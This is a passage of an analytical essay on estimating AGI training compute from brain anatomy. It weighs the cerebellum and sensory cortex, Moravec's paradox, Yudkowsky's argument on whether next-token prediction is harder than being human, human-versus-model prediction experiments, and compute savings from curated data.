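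The quick estimate is also too low for the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues report 28 million Purkinje cells rather than 15 million, and each cell has more synapses than the estimate allows. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, traced human Purkinje cells and found that each had 6 to 7 centimetres of dendrites, with about seven spines (the small bumps that hold most of the cell's synapses) per micrometre. From these measurements they estimated 400,000 to 600,000 spines per cell.

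*The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* (Masoli, Rizza and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly lower average of 360,000 spines per Purkinje cell, or about 10 trillion spines across 28 million cells. The granule cells' own inputs add only a few hundred billion synapses.

The two errors in the quick estimate nearly cancel. With 10 trillion synapses in the cerebellum and 164 trillion in the cortex, the cerebellum has about 6% of the total. With the highest spine estimate and the lowest count for the cortex, the cerebellum's share would be about 22%.

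The cerebellum's share could also be much lower than 6%, because many of these synapses may do very little. *How and Why the Cerebellum Recodes Input Signals* cites an experiment on adult rats in which an estimated 80% to 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells produced no detectable response. Masoli and colleagues similarly conclude that up to 85% may be silent, slow or only partly active. If only the remaining 15% matter, the share is about 1%.

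Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate includes compute for synapses and compute for determining whether each neuron fires, and the two have similar ranges. Leaving out the cerebellum would cut the compute for synapses by about 6%. If every neuron needed the same amount of compute for firing, it would cut that part by 80%, and the total by 43% if the two parts were equal. But a cerebellar granule cell, with a few inputs, presumably needs far less compute than a cortical neuron with 7,000, so the actual reduction is probably closer to 6%.

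### Movement, vision and language in the cortex

The cortex does some work for the body too. Walløe and colleagues report about 1.3 billion neurons in the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. Microscope counts give 19 to 23 billion neurons for the neocortex, by far the largest part of the cortex, so the motor cortex has about 6% of them. The occipital lobe, which mostly handles vision, has 3.6 to 4.2 billion, or about 19%. The prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's planning and reasoning, has around 6.5 billion, close to a third.

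Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the best-known language regions, cover about 3 of the roughly 50 areas on the traditional map of the cortex. That is about 6% of the areas, but not necessarily 6% of the cortex, because the areas differ in size. An AGI would still need to perform the functions of these language regions.

An AGI would also need to see. Engineers read drawings and doctors examine scans, so a system without vision couldn't do the full range of human cognitive work. A developer might leave vision out of a system meant only for text, but that would be a narrower goal than AGI.

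If synapses are spread evenly among the neurons of the cortex, the motor cortex has about 10 trillion of them. Leaving out the motor cortex and the cerebellum would then remove 12% of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum combined. Leaving out the whole occipital lobe as well would raise that to 29%.

Byrnes reached a similar view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He notes that the brain spends computation on things irrelevant to AGI, such as smell, and guesses that dropping them would save "a factor of 2 or something". Getting from 29% to the 50% he suggests would also mean leaving out most of the processing for hearing, touch and smell, so a factor of two is fairly generous.

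### How much a discount changes the estimate

If a fraction f of the brain's computation is unnecessary, the lifetime anchor falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − f), or log₁₀(1 / (1 − f)) orders of magnitude.

| Share of computation discarded | Lifetime anchor (FLOP) | Reduction in lifetime anchor (orders of magnitude) | Reduction in Cotra's neural-network anchors (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
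| None | 1e24 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | 9e23 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 29% | 7e23 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 5e23 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 2e23 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1e23 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The reduction is larger for Cotra's short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors because a smaller network also needs fewer data points. If parameters and running compute shrink together, training compute scales as network size to the power 1.8, so removing 90% of the network reduces training compute 63-fold rather than tenfold.

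The evolution anchor wouldn't change, because Cotra calculated it from the nervous systems of tiny worms, not the layout of the human brain.

Discarding 90% of the brain lowers the lifetime anchor by one order of magnitude, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed covers four. To move the estimate from the top of that range to the bottom, we would have to show that 99.99% of the brain is unnecessary. It's reasonable to apply the discount for the body because we know it lowers the estimate, but a factor of two only reduces the central estimate from 1e24 to 5e23 FLOP.

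### Living without a cerebellum

A brain region's size suggests how much compute developers could save by leaving out its functions, but only if they can do so without harming the rest of the system. People who lack part of the brain provide some evidence on whether that's possible.

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who was born without a cerebellum. Scans showed fluid where it should have been. She didn't speak intelligibly until she was six or walk without help until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady on her feet and slurred her words, but she understood language normally, was married and had a daughter. By the usual counts, she was missing about four-fifths of the neurons in a normal brain.

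But following a conversation is much easier than doing skilled professional work, and other studies found clear cognitive problems. *Disorders of cognitive and affective development in cerebellar malformations* (Tavano et al., 2007) describes 27 people born with a malformed cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, spatial tasks or language, and some had severe social difficulties. Their movement problems were often milder and tended to improve with age. Cerebellar malformations can occur alongside other brain abnormalities, which may have caused some of these problems.

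Damage later in life gives a cleaner comparison. In *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, Schmahmann and Sherman (1998) studied 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum and found problems with planning, abstract reasoning, working memory and verbal fluency, as well as changes in personality. Patients with sudden damage on both sides of the posterior lobe had the most marked symptoms. These problems aren't failures of muscle control, and an AGI would have to plan and reason abstractly.

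Anatomy also suggests that the cerebellum is involved in thinking. Buckner and colleagues (2011), in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*, used brain scans to find parts of the cerebellum and cortex whose activity rises and falls together. Most of the human cerebellum matched areas of the cortex that combine information and support thinking, rather than areas for movement. According to *Small but Mighty*, a review of myths about the cerebellum, the outer parts of the cerebellum expanded in evolution along with the cortical areas that support thinking. Herculano-Houzel also found that across mammal species, the number of neurons in the cerebellum rises with the number in the cortex. The human cerebellum is large by surface area too, according to *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex* (Sereno, Diedrichsen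 and colleagues, 2020).

The cerebellum clearly helps people think, even though they can do a lot of thinking without it, but that doesn't mean a machine needs one. Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for slow nerve signals, which travel at about 100 metres per second at best. On his account, it learns to predict the signals the cortex is about to send and supplies them early. Signals in a computer travel about a million times faster, so a machine might not need this help. Studying people who have lost their cerebellum can't test the idea, because their remaining neurons still send signals at the usual speed.

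### Living with half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one whole hemisphere of the cortex. Afterwards, the children usually have a weak arm and leg on the opposite side and lose half of their field of vision. *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) compared IQ scores from before and after the operation for 53 of the children. For 34 of them, the score changed by less than 15 points. Many already had a low IQ before surgery because of harm from the diseased hemisphere, so a stable score often meant a continuing disability.

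Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested face and word recognition in people whose childhood surgery had left them with one working hemisphere. Normally the right hemisphere is more involved in recognizing faces and the left in recognizing words. The patients' average accuracy was above 80% on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had left, though they did worse than people with two. One hemisphere can evidently take on much of the other's work if the surgery happens early enough.

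Ordinary variation between people also suggests that the human cortex can work with half as many neurons as some people have. Walløe and colleagues found between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in the neocortex among 94 Danish adults. Herculano-Houzel cites a study of families that found no significant correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability.

People can live with one hemisphere, which is evidence that the brain has spare capacity. But the argument that an AGI could do without the brain areas that serve the body depends on those areas being separable from the ones that do abstract thinking. The remaining hemisphere still has its own motor, visual and touch areas, and nobody has lived with only the regions that do abstract thinking.

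People born blind can reason well without sight, but this doesn't show that a person could think as well with a fifth less cortex, because blind people still use their visual cortex for other things. Bedny and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, found that it responds to spoken sentences.

### Moravec's paradox

The discount so far assumes that a machine would need as much computation for reasoning as the brain uses. Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect it to need far less. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

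His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had time to make them good at it. He believed abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. He argued that people find it hard because their brains are badly suited to it, and that it may not be very difficult in itself. If so, the number of neurons people use for reasoning is weak evidence of how much computation reasoning requires.

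Arithmetic is an extreme case. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a person who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses 1e16 FLOP of brain computation, while a computer needs only one FLOP. In 2009, the chess program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while running on a mobile phone. The phone's processor could do roughly 1e9 operations per second, a millionth of the estimate for the brain.

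In a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano argued more broadly that people might use their brains inefficiently when doing science, as they do when playing chess. He said a brain far smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess much better than a human. He found it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow would far outperform people at science and engineering if it were designed for those tasks. Byrnes checked the chess claim by comparing a network of under 50 million parameters, which he thinks is enough for superhuman play, with a honey bee's roughly 1 billion synapses.

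That comparison works for size but not always for compute. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, examined about 60,000 chess positions per second in its published matches. A network of this kind reuses most of its parameters for each of the board's 64 squares, so 50 million parameters could take up to 6e9 FLOP per position, or 4e14 FLOP/s at that speed. That's close to half of Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole human brain, so Pocket Fritz is better support for Christiano's point.

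Chess and arithmetic have exact rules, whereas a scientist has to decide which problems are worth working on and notice when a result looks wrong. Language models are a more relevant comparison because they handle open-ended questions. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7e10 FLOP per token, so processing four tokens per second, roughly human reading speed, takes 3e11 FLOP/s. This is less than 1/3,000 of the estimate for the brain. DeepSeek-V3 isn't AGI, but it does enough text-based work to suggest that much of this work needs far less computation than a brain uses.

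The evolutionary explanation also has a weakness, which is that abstract thought may be new but relies on old brain tissue. Herculano-Houzel found that a typical primate brain of human size would have about 93 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion in the human one. The human cortex is an enlarged version of an ordinary primate cortex, so its neurons and learning methods have had as long to improve as the rest of the primate brain. Evolution had plenty of time to make cortical learning efficient, even if it did little to adapt people to algebra. Moravec's argument therefore suggests large compute savings on particular kinds of reasoning and smaller ones on the general ability to learn.

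### When thinking uses the senses

Moravec also held that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. The main objection to leaving the body's share of the brain out of an estimate is similar. Supporters of embodied cognition argue that people think partly with the systems they use to perceive and act. If the same neurons do both jobs, an AGI without a body would still need their equivalent.

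Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental rotation of three-dimensional objects*, showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. The time they took increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their heads.

Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, taught people to think about birds that varied in the length of their necks and legs. As the people imagined a bird changing shape, brain scans picked up a repeating pattern much like the one that appears when people move through physical space. The brain seems to use its navigation system to organise ideas as well.

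Evidence that thought depends on the motor system is weaker. Hauk and colleagues (2004) found that reading words such as "kick" and "lick" activated parts of the motor system linked to the leg and the tongue. Mahon and Caramazza (2008) replied that this activity might be a side effect, spreading to the motor system after the reader has understood the word. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised and understood other people's arm movements as well as anyone else did, although they had never been able to make those movements.

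The motor cortex therefore looks easier to leave out than the systems for vision and space. But an AGI might need the function of those systems without needing the equivalent of all their tissue. Rotating an imagined object requires representing shapes and angles, but in much less detail than the eyes deliver. Developers might supply this ability with a small fraction of the visual cortex's compute, or a model might learn some of it from text. The reply is a good reason not to subtract whole regions from the estimate, but it doesn't show that an AGI must do everything those regions do.

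### Why AI models don't match the brain's proportions

If each synapse corresponded to a fixed number of parameters, the sizes of AI models for different tasks should be proportional to the sizes of the brain regions that handle those tasks. The sizes of models published in recent years are far from proportional to those of the regions.

The robot-control models OpenVLA (2024) and Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, have 7 billion and 3.3 billion parameters respectively. Among vision models, Meta's DINOv3 (2025) has about 7 billion and Google's ViT-22B (2023) has 22 billion. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The table compares these parameter counts with the regional synapse estimates above, again on the assumption that synapses are spread evenly across the cortex.

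| Task | Brain regions | Synapses | Model parameters | Synapses per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Motor cortex and cerebellum | 20 trillion | 3.3 to 7 billion | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Vision | Occipital lobe | 31 trillion | 7 to 22 billion | 1,400 to 4,400 |
| Language | Broca's and Wernicke's areas | 10 trillion | 671 billion | 15 |

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing a language model with only the brain's two language areas. The model also stores facts about chemistry and history and works through problems, which in a person involves much more of the brain. Comparing the model with the whole cortex gives about 240 synapses per parameter, still well below the ratios for vision and movement.

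Vision models also need fewer parameters because they reuse them. A typical layer in an image-recognition network might have 590,000 parameters and apply all of them at each of 3,136 positions in the picture, which makes about 1.8 billion connections. The brain can't share one synapse between thousands of places, so it would need a separate synapse for each connection. Not all vision models use this design, but most reuse their parameters across an image in some way.

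Robot models are small partly because they have to react quickly. The company Figure split its Helix system (2025) into a 7-billion-parameter network that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and an 80-million-parameter network that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Robot models also have little data to learn from. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot activity, while a 13-year-old has been awake for about 60,000 hours.

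Most importantly, these robots can't yet do what a human body does, so a small model that folds laundry slowly, and sometimes fails, isn't evidence that human dexterity needs only a few billion parameters. Model size may not be what limits robots at present. In its developers' tests on 29 tasks, OpenVLA had a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a larger Google model with 55 billion parameters. If Moravec was right about how much evolution went into movement, robots that match people may need much larger models, and an AGI that never has to control a body wouldn't need that extra size.

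## Is predicting everyone's writing harder than being one writer?

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the compute of the lifetime anchor, and the result wasn't AGI. The implications for AGI depend on how the model's training task compares with growing up. A child only has to become one competent adult, while a language model has to predict the writing of chemists, novelists, teenagers and spammers. If predicting all of them is harder, some of the model's compute went into things an AGI wouldn't need. But a model could become very good at predicting text and still lack abilities that AGI needs, because people rarely write down how they use them.

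### How log loss scores a prediction

Language models are trained to reduce their log loss, which is −log2(p) bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", and half of all writers would continue with "mat", a quarter with "sofa" and a quarter with "roof". The table shows how four sets of probabilities would score.

| Probability given to mat, sofa, roof | Loss if the word is "mat" (bits) | Loss if it is "sofa" or "roof" (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
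|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 33% each | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.15 | 4.32 | 2.24 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The first row has the lowest possible average because log loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often writers use each word. That average is still 1.5 bits because the text doesn't determine which word comes next. A person who always wrote "mat" would produce good English, since a writer needs only one acceptable next word. A model that was certain of "mat" would get the worst score in the table, because predicting well requires the right probability for every word writers might use.

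### Why text can be harder to predict than to write

Many people assume that a model trained on human writing can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that this is a mistake. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Much of the text on the internet records the results of processes outside the text, such as experiments, news events and hours of editing.
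2. Such results can be much harder to predict than they were to produce or write down.
3. Log loss falls whenever a model predicts them better, and it goes on falling past the level a human could reach.
4. The task is therefore not capped at human intelligence, or even at that of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.
5. Being a human isn't enough to do the task, so the task is harder than being a human.

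Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down what happened, but a predictor has to foresee the result from what came earlier in the paper. It also has to guess which nonsense word someone will make up, when the writer could choose anything. Predicting a person's exact mistake can also take more understanding than making it.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", the writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them once. The predictor sees 8633 first and has to work out 89. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which takes 24 divisions to reach 89. Dividing 8633 by 89 then gives 97.

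With larger numbers the difference becomes enormous. Multiplying two 125-digit primes by the method children learn at school takes about 16,000 single-digit multiplications. In 2020, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues used about 2,700 years of processor-core time to factor a 250-digit product of two such primes. If the list gave the primes first and the product last, the predictor would only have to multiply. So the difficulty comes from the order of the list, and the writer needn't be clever to create it.

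This shows that a predictor can need more ability than the writer. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, argues for the same conclusion against the common belief that a predictor can't be more capable than the smartest writers it predicts.

Predicting a crowd can also produce skill that nobody in the crowd has, for a different reason. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in online chess games between players rated 1,000 or below. When it always chose the move it considered most probable, it played at a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on a good move, so the most popular move tends to be better than a typical player's. The effect disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, apparently because their mistakes varied less.

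The first four steps therefore look right to me in substance, though the fourth is a modest claim. As one commenter on the post noted, almost any task leaves room to do better than humans, including chess and calculating digits of pi. How much of that room a training run will use is a separate question.

### What training rewards in practice

When a line of text gives the product of two 125-digit primes and then the primes themselves, a model that can't factor the product loses about 400 bits on the first prime. That's a huge loss for one line, but if such a line appeared once in every billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by only 0.0000004 bits per token.

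A model can still improve far more on ordinary text than on factoring. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula gives a loss of about 2.8 bits per token for Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. (The formula uses nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.) With unlimited parameters and data, the formula gives 2.4 bits. The remaining 0.4 bits are about a million times what the model could gain from factoring. Gradient descent moves a network towards whatever reduces its average loss fastest, so the network will improve on common words, facts and styles long before it makes progress on factoring.

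A perfect predictor could get below even 2.4 bits. That figure comes from fitting a curve to real networks, so it includes both random choices and regularities that no network in the experiments came close to finding. A predictor with unlimited computation could find more of those regularities, for example by factoring every number.

Another commenter gave an example of why we can infer little from how hard a task is to do perfectly. Imagine a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing moves at random.

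Yudkowsky's argument is about how capable a model could become before further improvement stopped helping it predict text. He doesn't claim that language models will factor large numbers, and he wrote that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways. An estimate of AGI compute depends instead on the loss at which a model would have the abilities of an AGI and the compute needed to reach that loss. Even if a task is impossible to do perfectly, training on it can give a model those abilities with little compute.

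### Do brains face the same task?

The commenter who wrote the longest reply under the post, apparently the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, accepts that prediction isn't capped at human level but rejects the idea that it's harder than being human. The reply refers readers to an essay Kulveit co-wrote, and he has made the same comparison between brains and language models elsewhere.

According to the reply, a large part of what brains do is predict their own sensory input, and this task is also open-ended. A friend of the author's helped to analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required his brain to model what huge numbers of particle collisions would produce. In the limit, predicting what the eyes will see next and predicting the internet both require understanding everything in the universe that anyone could understand. The two systems differ in what data they get, how they're built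 and how much computation they have.

The reply also argues that a system with limited resources won't use them on hopeless predictions. A person's random errors are about as predictable as lottery numbers, so modelling them would mostly be a waste. Nor does being given a hard task make anyone smarter. For example, a person wouldn't become smarter if they were offered a million dollars to solve a famous open problem in five minutes.

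*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) uses Plato's cave to describe how the two kinds of data differ. People in the cave see only shadows of the world. A language model is in a second cave, further away, where it can only hear the people in the first cave talk about the shadows. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a point similar to the reply's: a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say.

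Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't compared the model's task with every task one might say a brain is trying to do. He meant that an actual human's abilities aren't enough for the model's task. He was arguing against the view that imitating human text can't produce more than human ability, and he agreed it would be false to say that the model's task is harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to do. Kulveit, if he wrote the reply, accepted that imitating human text can produce more than human ability but still thought parts of Yudkowsky's argument for this were wrong.

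The two sides disagree much less than the exchange suggests, since both think training on text could in principle take a model past human ability. The reply seems right that we can't say which task is harder without saying how well each must be done. GPT-4 predicts web text better than people can but can't do many things that people do, and neither fact shows which task is harder. For the same reason, "harder than being a human" doesn't give us a number by which to multiply or divide the lifetime anchor.

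### Thirty bits to identify a writer

It might still seem that predicting a billion people must take vastly more than being one of them. Working out which of them is writing turns out to be a small part of the burden, at least in terms of information. Picking one out of a billion takes:

log2(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 bits

Suppose a model already contained a good predictor for each writer. By the mixture bound, if it started without any information about who wrote a text, its total loss would be at most 30 bits higher than if it were given the writer's name. For a 1,000-token article, this is at most 0.03 bits per token. The difference would usually be smaller, because many of the predictors would make similar predictions and the model wouldn't need to distinguish between those writers.

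Knowing who the writer is doesn't make the text predictable. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on facts, goals and social circumstances that the preceding text may not contain. For example, a writer who has just received bad news knows it before the reader does. But a model that had to predict only one person would have the same problem, so it doesn't make predicting everyone harder than predicting one person.

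Yudkowsky doubts that a good predictor is a machine that can simulate anyone plus a simpler part that works out whom to simulate, because working out exactly who is talking and what they are thinking can be very hard. He's right that inferring even a few bits of information can take a lot of computation. For example, to apply the mixture bound exactly, a model would have to run all billion predictors on every token.

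How much harder it is to predict everyone therefore depends on how much of what one predictor learns can be reused across writers. A rough calculation suggests that in existing models nearly all of it is. If DeepSeek-V3's training text came from a billion writers in equal amounts, each contributed about 15,000 tokens, or 11,000 words. The model has 671 parameters for each writer, while a single human brain has at least 1e14 synapses. The model has no room for a billion separate minds, or even a rough description of each, so most of what it learns must be common to many writers, such as grammar, facts, ways of arguing and ordinary human motives.

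Experiments on adapting models support the same conclusion. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fitted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to new tasks by training only 4.7 million additional ones, about 0.003% as many. On several tasks it did about as well as when they retrained the whole network. So a specialised skill can be a very small addition to a large shared base. But capturing how one person thinks might take more parameters than the tasks they tested, which included summarising conversations and writing database queries.

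Predicting everyone's writing is therefore far less than a billion times harder than predicting one person's. It is harder mostly because no single writer knows all the languages, subjects and styles involved.

### People against language models at prediction

People don't practise guessing the next token, so it isn't obvious how well they would do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this with an online game. Players saw the start of a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. They then saw the right answer and guessed the next token. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses.

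The players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an earlier account of the same experiment, gave GPT-3 49%, which is still well ahead of the players. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player. Practice made little difference over the time people played. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

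Part of the gap arose because models learn from billions of examples how the tokeniser splits up words, which the players hadn't studied. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, the gap shrank considerably, though people still did worse than the models.

Language models are trained to minimize log loss, which depends on the whole set of probabilities and not only on the top guess. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second game showed 54 players a passage and two possible next tokens. One token came from the real text, and the other was generated by GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. Players estimated the probability that the first token was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. From 1,640 of these comparisons, the researchers estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average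 log loss. People's perplexity was worse than that of both GPT-2-small and a toy model with two layers.

This second result is much less secure. The estimate assumes that all players have the same probabilities, and it rests on only 120 points in the texts. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people are generally bad at judging whether something is 90% or 99% likely, a difference that can have a large effect on log loss. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and his results imply a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token. That range includes the scores of small language models, about 12 to 29 in the researchers' own measurements. But Shannon used different texts, and his main subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been unusually good at guessing.

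People's brains may also predict words better than people can report. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast. The recordings contained information about the next word before the speaker said it. But when other people deliberately guessed the words of the same podcast, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

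Later work has found two ways in which language models' predictions differ from people's. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, asked people to predict passages that repeated. People and GPT-2 made similar predictions the first time through. On the repeats, the model became almost perfect because it still had the earlier wording available, while people had forgotten much of it. Oh and Schuler (2023) compared models' predictions with how long people take to read each word. Larger models predict text better than smaller ones, but their predictions matched the reading times less well. This seems to be partly because large models are much better than human readers at predicting names and other rare words.

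Both findings suggest that models do well partly because of their memory of the current passage and their training data. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same possibility about the Shlegeris result and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

The size of the model that beat everyone may be the most useful number here for estimating AGI compute. That model, GPT-Neo-125M, has 125 million parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the formula used earlier, its training took 2e20 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the lifetime anchor. So predicting web text as well as people do is easy for a machine. But GPT-Neo-125M struggles to write a coherent page, so beating people at prediction doesn't require people's other abilities.

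### What an AGI could leave out

Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the skills differ because a model that predicts text has to devote capacity to anything that affects the next token, including quirks of wording that don't affect whether the text is sensible. A model that only had to write could settle on one reasonable continuation. The earlier account also suggests that next-token prediction is probably much less efficient than other tasks per bit of training data. Developers use it because the data is so cheap.

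If predicting everyone's writing is harder than being one writer, a model trained on a narrower range of text should be able to write coherently at a much smaller size. Eldan and Li (2023) tested this in *TinyStories* with simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with under 10 million parameters learned to write fluent, consistent stories of this kind. Models more than ten times as large, such as GPT-2-small, rarely produce more than a few coherent words after training on ordinary web text.

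Selected data can also save compute on more useful skills. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 7 billion tokens of carefully filtered code and artificial textbooks and exercises. Training made about eight passes over this data and took roughly 4e20 FLOP. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, phi-1 solved 51% on the first attempt. StarCoder, a model of the same period with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens using about 9e22 FLOP and solved 34%. Phi-1 did better with about 200 times less compute, but it was much narrower. It worked mainly in Python, and its training exercises closely resembled the style of the test.

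Microsoft's later phi-4 shows more directly that a model's reasoning ability need not match its breadth of knowledge. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) compares this 14-billion-parameter model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which generated much of phi-4's training data.

| Test | What it measures | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science problems | 56% | 51% |
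| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 3% | 39% |

Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out at 8e23 FLOP. That's slightly less than the lifetime anchor and about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3 used.

These savings leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, an earlier model than GPT-4o, took about 2e25 FLOP, or 25 times as much as phi-4. Counting only the student's training is like counting only a child's lifetime and ignoring evolution. Later developers can get the same savings, but whoever builds the first AGI may have to train the teacher too, or find another way to produce such good data.

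We can also roughly estimate the size of the extra knowledge. The psychologist Thomas Landauer, in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about 1e9 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that networks can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 could store 1.3e12 bits, over a thousand times as much as an adult retains, and a network could store one person's facts in about 500 million parameters. But DeepSeek-V3 may not use all of its capacity for facts, and Landauer's estimate covers what people can recall or recognise, not skills such as planning an experiment.

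The training compute saved depends on how many parameters and tokens serve only the unwanted knowledge. Because training compute is proportional to their product, cutting each by half would reduce DeepSeek-V3's total fourfold, to 8e23 FLOP. Cutting each by nine tenths would reduce it a hundredfold, to 3e22. But a network may need broad reading to learn to reason, so cutting the text could also weaken its reasoning. An AGI also has to cover roughly the full range of cognitive work, which takes the knowledge of many professions. It could look up some of this, as people do, but it would still need to remember more than one person does.

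A small network can sometimes do well without training on text. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained one with 7 million parameters to solve puzzles made of coloured grids. It solved 45% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set and beat several large language models of the time. But it can only solve such puzzles, and its training included worked examples from the same puzzles it had to complete. This is evidence that a particular kind of reasoning can take little compute, and much weaker evidence about how much a general mind needs.

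### What prediction may not teach

Text prediction may also miss abilities that AGI needs, so a low loss can be misleading. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple planning task that shows this problem. Several paths lead out from a central point. The network receives a scrambled list of all the connections and the end point of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre.

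Only the first step is difficult, because it requires looking ahead to see which path leads to the goal. Every later step follows the single connection onwards. During ordinary training, the network always sees the correct path up to the token it is predicting, so it learns to follow connections. This gives it a low loss on nearly every token, but it never learns to choose the first step better than by guessing. Networks trained to write the path backwards from the goal learned the task easily. The same kind of network could therefore represent the solution, and the failure came from how training presented the problem.

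As with the list of primes, the order of the text determines how much work the predictor has to do. The important step here makes up only a small part of the loss, so a model can predict the text very well overall and still fail the task every time it guesses that step wrong. Plans in real documents are similar, because someone decides what to do, often for reasons the reader never sees, and then describes the details at length.

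Text also gives a model no experience of acting. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit argues that language models otherwise fit active inference, the neuroscientific theory that brains both predict the world and act to make their predictions come true. When he wrote in 2023, the models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result. Yann LeCun went further in 2022, according to Dubois's *From Tokens to States* (2026), arguing that general intelligence requires replacing token-by-token prediction with networks that predict the state of the world in an abstract form. Dubois considers this contrast too sharp and treats language models as a limited kind of world model that developers can extend gradually.

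Developers already provide some of the missing practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a 2024 review of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called the limits of pure text prediction academic because models by then also learned from human ratings and artificial data.

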